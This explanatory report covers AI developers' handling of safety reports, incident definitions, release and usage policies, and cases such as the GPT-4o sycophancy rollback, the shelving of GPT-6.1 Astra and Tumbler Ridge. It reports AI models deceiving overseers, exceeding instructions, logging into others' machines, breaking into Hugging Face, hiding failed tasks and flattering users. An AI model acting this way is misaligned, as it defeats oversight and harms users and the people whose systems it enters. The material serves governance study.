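# How AI developers should handle safety reports from staff, disclose incidents and answer the press

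## What counts as a safety failure, and who has to answer for it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models, test them, use them internally and sell access to them. At any stage, a model may do something dangerous, a safeguard may fail, or someone may skip a check. Employees often notice before anyone outside the company can. Managers then have to decide whether to delay or withdraw the model, whom to tell, and what to say to reporters. For most of the industry's short history, companies made these decisions alone. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws requiring developers to report the most serious incidents, and developers handle the rest under their own rules.

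### Failures, incidents, near misses and reports

A safety failure occurs when a model, safeguard or procedure does not do what safety requires of it, even if nobody is harmed. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions no injured users, but the replies were harmful enough that OpenAI began to withdraw the update completely three days after finishing the rollout.

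An incident is an event in which a safety failure caused harm or nearly did. It would be an incident, for example, if a chatbot explained how to build a bomb to a user planning an attack, and the user then set the bomb off. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list help with planning explosives attacks among the harms that general-purpose AI has already contributed to.

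A near miss is an incident that stops before it causes harm. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) might escape its closed test environment and reach another firm's server, where an administrator cuts the connection before the agent can copy anything.

A safety report is a concern that someone working for an AI developer raises inside the company about an AI system or its handling. For example, a tester makes a safety report when she writes to her manager that the team skipped a required test. Skipping a required test is a safety failure regardless of what the test would have found. Her message is still a safety report even if she is mistaken and the team did run the test.

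Near misses are harder to define. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, bases its test on whether something outside the system prevented the harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. It usually excludes a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked. By that standard, an agent that tries to leave its test environment but is blocked by a barrier has not caused a near miss, though its developer would surely want to know about the attempt.

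Lawmakers define a safety failure differently again. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that they differ on whether an event without harm counts as an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, for instance, uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it.

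| Definition | Term | Does an event without harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, an intergovernmental body | AI incident | No; it is an "AI hazard" |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | No. It takes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| California's SB 53, which New York's RAISE Act follows | Critical safety incident | In one case: a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
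| AI Incident Database | AI incident | Yes, if an outside factor prevented the harm |
| Wei and Heim | Incident | Yes |

The AI Incident Database would list the case of the agent that the administrator cut off in time, provided the story became public. The EU definition excludes it. The Californian definition includes it only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that pointed to a risk of catastrophe, and the engineers had not built the test to provoke the deception. A developer that records only what the law names will have no record of close calls like this one.

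Other industries log near misses. Texas Department of Insurance guidance for employers cites about 300 near misses for every serious injury or death. That ratio comes from early studies of factory accidents, safety researchers dispute it, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for AI. Logging near misses is useful whatever the ratio, because a near miss exposes the same fault as an accident with much less harm. But it is hard to get people to report them. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment, partly because the threat of a fine deters people from volunteering what they know.

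### Why staff usually know first

Staff work with a new model before the public sees it. They run the tests, read the logs and may already use the model in their own work, which the industry calls internal deployment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers also have complete documentation of their systems and know which tools they connected to them. Outsiders cannot analyse incident files that the company does not share. Automated monitoring catches some incidents but misses many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team at OpenAI saw agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert, and well before those agents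 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

For AI, the evidence is mostly cases like that one, but research on corporate fraud comes closer to a count. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who had brought large American corporate frauds to light. Employees came first with 19% of cases, ahead of industry regulators (16%) and the media and auditors (14% each). The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to find such frauds, revealed 6%. NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the sample as 230 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. It adds that fraud tends to surface through people who meet it in their ordinary work and have no strong reason to keep quiet.

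A newer survey gives employees a larger role in exposing fraud, but it covers occupational fraud, which is typically committed against the employer, and employers want to hear about that. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners examined 2,402 cases for its 2026 report. Tips exposed 43% of them, Professional Security reported, and employees supplied 55% of the tips, according to CFO Brew. Dyck and colleagues studied frauds that companies themselves had committed, which seem closer to the case of a safety report about a model that the company wants to ship. Employees exposed 19% of those frauds, the largest share but still a small one. Plenty of employees presumably knew and said nothing.

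Staff are well placed to see a failure before a model is released, but outsiders are well placed to see the harm afterwards. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology.

Companies can justify keeping some of what they know from the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) grants that publishing details of internal use could reveal proprietary methods to competitors, or show attackers and misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) how to evade safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues accept such trade-offs but think the industry could publish much more before facing them. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers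 averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for whistleblowing largely because insiders' reports may be one of the few ways to learn of a problem that trade secrecy hides from outsiders. But in a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

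### The company as judge of the warning

The managers who receive a safety report work for the company that would pay for acting on it. Delaying a release costs revenue and may let a competitor release first.

The GPT-4o update shows how this can go wrong without any bad faith. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, so the testers had only their impressions to support their concern. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against these results and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". Nothing in its post-mortem suggests that anyone hid a danger. But one of the results that favoured release measured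 how much users liked the product, which is also what a company needs in order to sell it, so the evidence for release was hard to separate from the commercial interest in it.

Older industries have worse examples. Bommasani and colleagues recount that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called climate projections uncertain. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the results elsewhere.

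Companies can reply that haste is not clearly in their interest, because a public failure loses them customers and invites lawsuits, and they want to convince policymakers that they have the risks under control. Nobody else knows enough to judge a warning about an unreleased model within hours, so the company probably has to make the first judgement. That makes it more important that somebody else can review the judgement later.

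### Who can hold a developer to account

Six parties can do some of that reviewing, with very different views into the company and very different powers.

- Managers see their own teams' records and whatever staff choose to show them. Those with enough authority can order a test, hold back a launch or withdraw a model, and they may also be the people with a launch date to meet.
- The board of directors sees mostly what management brings to it. It can demand the company's records and, in the last resort, dismiss the chief executive.
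- Outside evaluators are independent organisations, such as METR, that a developer lets test its models or examine an incident. They see what their contract allows and can compel nothing. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.
- Regulators and state prosecutors see what the law obliges a developer to report, and can demand more where a statute gives them the power. Alabama's attorney general, for one, sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in. Many countries have little to build on: Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.
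- Courts see nothing until someone brings a case. They can then order the company to hand over documents, make executives testify under oath, award damages and forbid conduct.
- Journalists see public records and what their sources tell them. They cannot make anyone answer, but publicity has an effect of its own. In 2024 OpenAI backed down after press coverage of a departing researcher who had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, Sayidali and colleagues write.

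Apart from the managers, all of them depend heavily on what someone inside the company wrote down or passed on.

### The rules a developer writes for itself

People often run three kinds of company document together, and a safety report may concern any of them.

A release policy is a company's internal rules on which tests and approvals a model needs before staff use it or customers can buy it. OpenAI's post-mortem illustrates how a company reviews a model before release. OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's skills, had experienced staff use it, ran safety evaluations that could block the launch, and then tested the model with a small number of users. For frontier models and risky new products, it added red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

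A safety framework is a published document that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. Frameworks cover the most severe risks. Microsoft's tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. In the framework, Microsoft also tells employees that they can raise concerns about it anonymously and with protection from retaliation, according to the extracts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A model can satisfy such a framework and still be unfit for release, for example because it flatters users. OpenAI conceded that its review of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review of the risks it was tracking.

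An acceptable-use policy covers what customers and staff may do with a model, and what happens to those who break the rules.

The case of the bomb-maker's chatbot falls under all of these. The user broke the acceptable-use policy. The release policy covers whether anyone had tested how the model answers such requests. If the model's knowledge of weapons called for stronger safeguards than it had, the developer should have identified that under its safety framework.

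The documents also differ in legal force. Bommasani and colleagues warned in June 2025 that a company might release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. California's SB 53 has since made it illegal for the largest developers to depart from their published frameworks, with a civil penalty for violations. A rule that appears only in an internal release policy usually has no such legal backing, so an employee who reports a breach of it may be reporting something legal.

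### The order of the work

A developer first needs release and acceptable-use policies, because a company in the middle of a launch is badly placed to write the rule for stopping it. Next it needs a channel through which staff can raise concerns, and someone with the authority to act on them. It must protect the person who made a safety report from the day the report arrives, before investigators begin asking who knew what. The investigation comes after that, though legal deadlines may require the company to notify regulators before it ends. The people harmed, investors and the public also have their own claims to be told. Reporters can call at any point, sometimes before the company has worked out what happened. Boards, auditors and outside raters are responsible for checking whether these arrangements work, and they need a record of earlier cases to do so.

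## Release policies: who can stop a model and on what evidence

Suppose a tester finds on a Tuesday that a model due out on Thursday sometimes deletes files to hide that it has failed a task. Her manager can hold the launch only if he has the authority to do so, or can reach someone who has it before Thursday. A release policy has to settle several things before anyone has a launch date to protect:

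- which models and uses it covers, including small updates to old models and use by the company's own staff
- which tests the team must run, and which results stop a launch
- who recommends, who decides, and who may overrule the decision
- where the tester's objection goes on record if the launch goes ahead anyway
- what would make the company withdraw the model later.

Companies keep much of their policy on who can stop a model's release, and on what evidence, private. But they publish their safety frameworks, which serve as release policies for the gravest risks. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) differ on these questions, and some barely cover them.

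### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. For the first, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

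The decision goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, for which OpenAI has fixed in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers.
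3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards stand in the way and how well they work.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group can't stop a model. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The group can still be frank, and OpenAI undertakes to document its decisions and reasoning, so there would be a record if the chief executive overrode it. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. But the procedure doesn't provide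 for a minority opinion within the group, or for an objection from the tester who found the deleted files. She would have to use OpenAI's general policy on raising concerns.

The framework is also weak on withdrawal. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it does not commit to taking a model down, whatever it finds.

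*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. It objected that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection seems right, because whoever makes the decision can choose how to interpret "sufficiently".

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public summary for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

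### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic began with a stricter promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy also created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company followed it.

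Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had more power than OpenAI's advisers. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in mid-2025, the chief executive and the officer together decided whether a model had stayed below a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board. A chief executive who wanted to launch a model therefore needed the officer's agreement, although the officer was also an Anthropic employee.

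Anthropic rebuilt its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use, and that it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. The current text, version 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July and no longer includes the earlier promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, and much of the rest sets rules for the timing, contents, publication, redaction and external review of Risk Reports. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

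Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind tests for these levels throughout a model's life, prepares plans for when a model reaches one, and involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". This version added a section on governance, where readers would expect to learn who decides. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

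| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025; OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change it | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Basis for a decision | High and Critical thresholds in three areas | Risk Reports; until 2026, fixed levels with required protections | Critical Capability Levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | In the 2025 version, chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Internal governance, described only thinly |
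| Check from outside management | Board can reverse; outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted | Outside review of Risk Reports | Outside parties where required or appropriate |

### Why the rules must cover a model nobody has released

A model can be dangerous before its release, because staff may connect it to the company's code, passwords and internal network months before customers get it. Another concern in OpenAI's framework is that models that are good at hacking might get round the closed test environments and monitoring that the company relies on to track its other risks. So the framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than what came before. A model at the High level in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety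 reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had taken actions nobody asked for while working on long tasks inside the company. After these incidents, OpenAI built a new monitoring system, replayed some of the earlier situations and redeployed the model. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to other machines under its user's name without good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

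Rules for "internal deployment" may not cover training runs and tests. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it had thought were the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

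OpenAI's new rules are much more specific than anything in the Preparedness Framework. Monitoring is now compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as a model called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers every use of tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it immediately alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, a large overhead for models that don't yet bring in revenue.

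By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided risk management into three stages: containing models during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. A release policy probably needs a separate decision at each stage, because a model can be safe enough for an isolated test but not safe enough to have an engineer's passwords.

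### April 2025: the GPT-4o update

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025. Nine days later it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The framework did not help stop it, because flattery is not a tracked capability. OpenAI had just removed persuasion, the closest category, because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The framework does cover small updates, but only if they cause an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and this one mainly changed the model's manner.

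The ordinary launch review therefore had to catch the fault, but in that review good automated scores and a small user trial outweighed the expert testers' unease.

OpenAI's post-mortem also discusses where the flattery came from. The company had combined several changes that each seemed an improvement, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This makes the trial look like weaker evidence, because people often like being flattered, and OpenAI had tested the model partly on whether it won approval after training it partly to do so. The testers' unease was the only evidence in the review that didn't have this flaw.

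The reversal was quick:

- Thursday 24 April: the rollout began, and it finished the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

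In early May OpenAI announced changes to its launch rules. It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and even when user trials looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some users choose to try models early, and announce even subtle updates.

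The first of these matters most, because it lets an expert's impression stop a model's release. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to be uneasy, or how uneasy, and it still decides how much weight to give their concerns. A stricter rule would be easy to write. For instance, if an expert tester objects in writing, the launch could wait until the person with the final decision has answered in writing. If the tester is wrong, this would delay the launch by a day or two. In April 2025, the rule would have forced the decision-maker to explain why a test of what users liked should outweigh a warning that the model was too eager to please.

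### September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI stopped a model before release because of how it behaved. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

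Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved Astra 6.1 because the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it did worse than earlier models on both counts. The two faults are worse together because an agent that oversteps can do damage, and one that also deceives may hide it.

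Who made the decision is less clear. Ray and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attribute it to OpenAI as a company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made it, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it.

It is also unclear which rule the model failed. The framework has no threshold for deception and lists a model's tendency to undermine safeguards, including by deception, as a subject for research. That tendency becomes a formal obstacle only if the model is also rated High or Critical in a tracked area, in which case the safeguards must hold up against it. GPT-6 Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity, so its successor very likely faced that test. OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o to treat deception as a reason to block a launch would lead to the same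 result.

OpenAI handled this better than it did in April 2025. It had tests for the behaviour that worried it, and it accepted a bad result even though the launch was weeks away. But it already had a very strong model on sale, so holding back an upgrade was presumably easier than holding back GPT-6 Astra would have been. Cancelling a public launch also does not settle whether staff may keep using the model. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its models to be safe while they are still inside the company, as well as after customers have them. A release policy should require the company to decide about internal use when it cancels a launch, and to record the decision.

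On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as something to work towards. The first decision about whether to stop a model would then come during training rather than at launch.

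Better documents will not help much if the tests behind them are unreliable. In December OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour. Each can miss problems. A known weakness of fixed tests is that a model may recognise it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. A bad result like GPT-6.1 Astra's is therefore stronger evidence than a good one.

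Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but still finds the episode worrying, arguing that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If OpenAI had judged the same results acceptable, it would presumably have released the model in October.

### Should a threshold bind the company that wrote it?

The strongest reason for a binding threshold is that a company sets it before it knows what it would lose by stopping a release. Two weeks before a launch, almost any result can look like an exception. A fixed threshold also lets outsiders compare what a company did with what it promised, and California can now fine the largest developers for not following their published frameworks.

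People who prefer judgement have two main arguments. The first is that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, and the careful developer has less influence over how. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework allows for such competition by letting OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

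Defenders of binding thresholds can reply that this lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, because it is easy to be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition, at a time when it was losing customers. OpenAI's defenders can answer that the public would at least hear about the change, while a company with an absolute rule and a strong reason to break it might quietly reinterpret the rule.

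The second argument is that thresholds fixed years ahead measure the wrong things. The two cases above support it. OpenAI's capability thresholds were no help with GPT-4o, and its framework had no threshold for the reported faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases somebody had to judge how the model behaved. But in the GPT-4o case that judgement failed under the pressure that binding rules are meant to resist.

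Anthropic's change of policy raises the same dispute. A promise to pause that a company would not keep is worth little, and it may mislead governments that rely on it. GovAI notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Published Risk Reports with outside review at least show people what the company knows. The objection is that these reports inform people but do not stop anything. Under the old policy, an employee could point to a missing protection and demand a pause. Now she would have to persuade the company that the risk was unacceptable. California's penalties may also push other companies away from exact promises, since the state can enforce any that appear in a published framework.

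The first test of a Critical threshold came in August 2026, and both sides of the debate over release policies can cite it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches this level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. By 18 August, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads remained paused, while those that met the new security requirements went ahead. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended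 systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Two days later, OpenAI announced Astra's release in its *Safety overview* (2026), with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

So the threshold, along with the Hugging Face break-in, prompted expensive action within days, which a vaguer policy might not have done. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the public launch. In that time OpenAI judged whether the model had reached the threshold, worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed, and judged that those safeguards were in place. It may have been right each time, but under the framework nobody outside the company had a say in these judgments.

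Release policies probably shouldn't depend on a fixed numerical threshold, because the next dangerous behaviour may not be one that anybody has set a threshold for. A company can instead commit to what it will do while it is unsure. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this for monitoring by pausing the activity unless staff can show that the alarm is false. The same default would work for releases. A failed test or a written objection from an expert tester would block the model's release, both inside and outside the company, until a named person gave reasons for allowing it. That person would still be making a judgement under competitive pressure, but testers would no longer have to prove by a deadline that the model was dangerous.

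## Acceptable-use policies: what users and staff may do, and when to call the police

Customers can use a model to commit crimes even if it passed every test before release. Besides listing banned uses, an acceptable-use policy should include instructions for the developer's staff on how to find customers who break the rules, how to punish them, and when to call the police. Published policies list prohibitions at length but cover enforcement in much less detail.

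### What customers may do

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) in December 2024. All three companies ban child sexual abuse material, support for violent extremism, malware, fraud and sexual images of people who did not consent. OpenAI and Anthropic also ban work on weapons, including conventional ones, while Google has no separate weapons clause. Google reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

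Some uses are allowed only with human oversight. Anthropic has the most exact rules. If a bank uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to recommend refusing a loan, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the bank must tell the applicant that it used AI. An insurer can skip the review when it pays a claim in full, because the decision favours the customer. If machinery could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and the equipment itself must enforce limits on speed or force. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes automated actions in fields such as housing and medicine, and Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously damage someone's rights.

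OpenAI bans customers from exposing minors to graphic violence, promoting unhealthy dieting to them or offering them sexual or violent role-play. Anthropic refers companies that build products for children to separate guidelines. A developer also has to decide what its own chatbot may say to a child, and should expect outsiders to read those rules eventually, as happened when Meta's rules leaked.

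OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid people to attack their safeguards without permission. They have reason to, since a researcher's attack can look just like a criminal's. But an outsider who finds a serious fault this way can't report it without admitting to breaking the rules. A developer could promise not to punish people who report such faults promptly and have done no harm.

### The developer's own staff and agents

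Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, which appears to include employees. It does not cover things only employees can do, such as running an unreleased model, turning off a safeguard or reading users' conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) does address reading conversations. It says that the company's reviewers have limited access to user data, work within secure systems and are bound by confidentiality.

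A developer needs an internal policy for the rest. It should state who may run a model without its usual safeguards and for what purpose, and require a log of each use. Staff who break these rules should face penalties, as customers do when they break theirs.

Someone should be responsible for what each AI agent does. Anthropic holds customers responsible for whatever their agents do through browsers and other tools. The same rule would work for a developer's own staff. Whoever starts an agent would be responsible for its actions, including in tests like those in which Anthropic's own agents acted on real websites.

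### Detection, penalties and appeals

OpenAI uses automated systems to flag accounts. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Google also combines automated and human checks, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

A novelist researching a murder and a person planning one may set off the same automated flag, so penalties should come in steps. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them, or end their access entirely. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and, after repeated ones, may restrict their whole Google account, so they could lose access to far more than a chatbot. OpenAI aims to ban users as soon as it confirms a serious enough offence.

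| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on high-stakes uses | Human review | Qualified reviewer and disclosure; independent safety limits on machinery | Human supervision |
| Customers' agents | Human review of high-stakes actions | Customer responsible for all the agent's actions | No separate rule |
| Penalties | Loss of access, extended to the user's other accounts | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination | Notice, then restrictions after repeated violations |
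| Appeal | Yes | None set out in the policy itself | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse | Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house | Reports to the relevant authorities | Banned; no reporting rule in the policy |
| Planned violence | Tells police of an "imminent and credible" risk to others | No reporting rule in the policy | No reporting rule in the policy |

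OpenAI's rule on planned violence comes from its April 2026 statement on community safety. None of the three companies' usage policies mentions that the company might report a planned shooting to the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had over several days described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of the *Wall Street Journal* story that revealed the debate. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

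On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) attributes this account to the authorities and adds that around two dozen others were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, after the attack.

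O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. The Standard reported that OpenAI set the threshold that high because it thought broader alerts could cause unintended harm.

Accounts of who made the decision conflict. According to The Standard's summary of the *Journal* story, some employees saw signs of real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders refused. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff themselves decided against alerting them. In September, thirty people who had been at the school sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that the investigators had recommended telling the RCMP and that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles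 public relations, had overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role. At least one complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when they do not have direct knowledge.

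A written record could settle much of this. If investigators recommend passing a user's details to the police, whoever refuses should have to sign the refusal and give reasons.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public. In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* alleged that ChatGPT had helped her get round OpenAI's safety rules (Joveski, 2026, *B.C. officials "shocked" and "angry" after report*). A further media report in November alleged that the chatbot had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). A ban punishes the user but does little about the danger to other people, and the company may lose track of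 the user.

### What OpenAI changed and what Canada asked for

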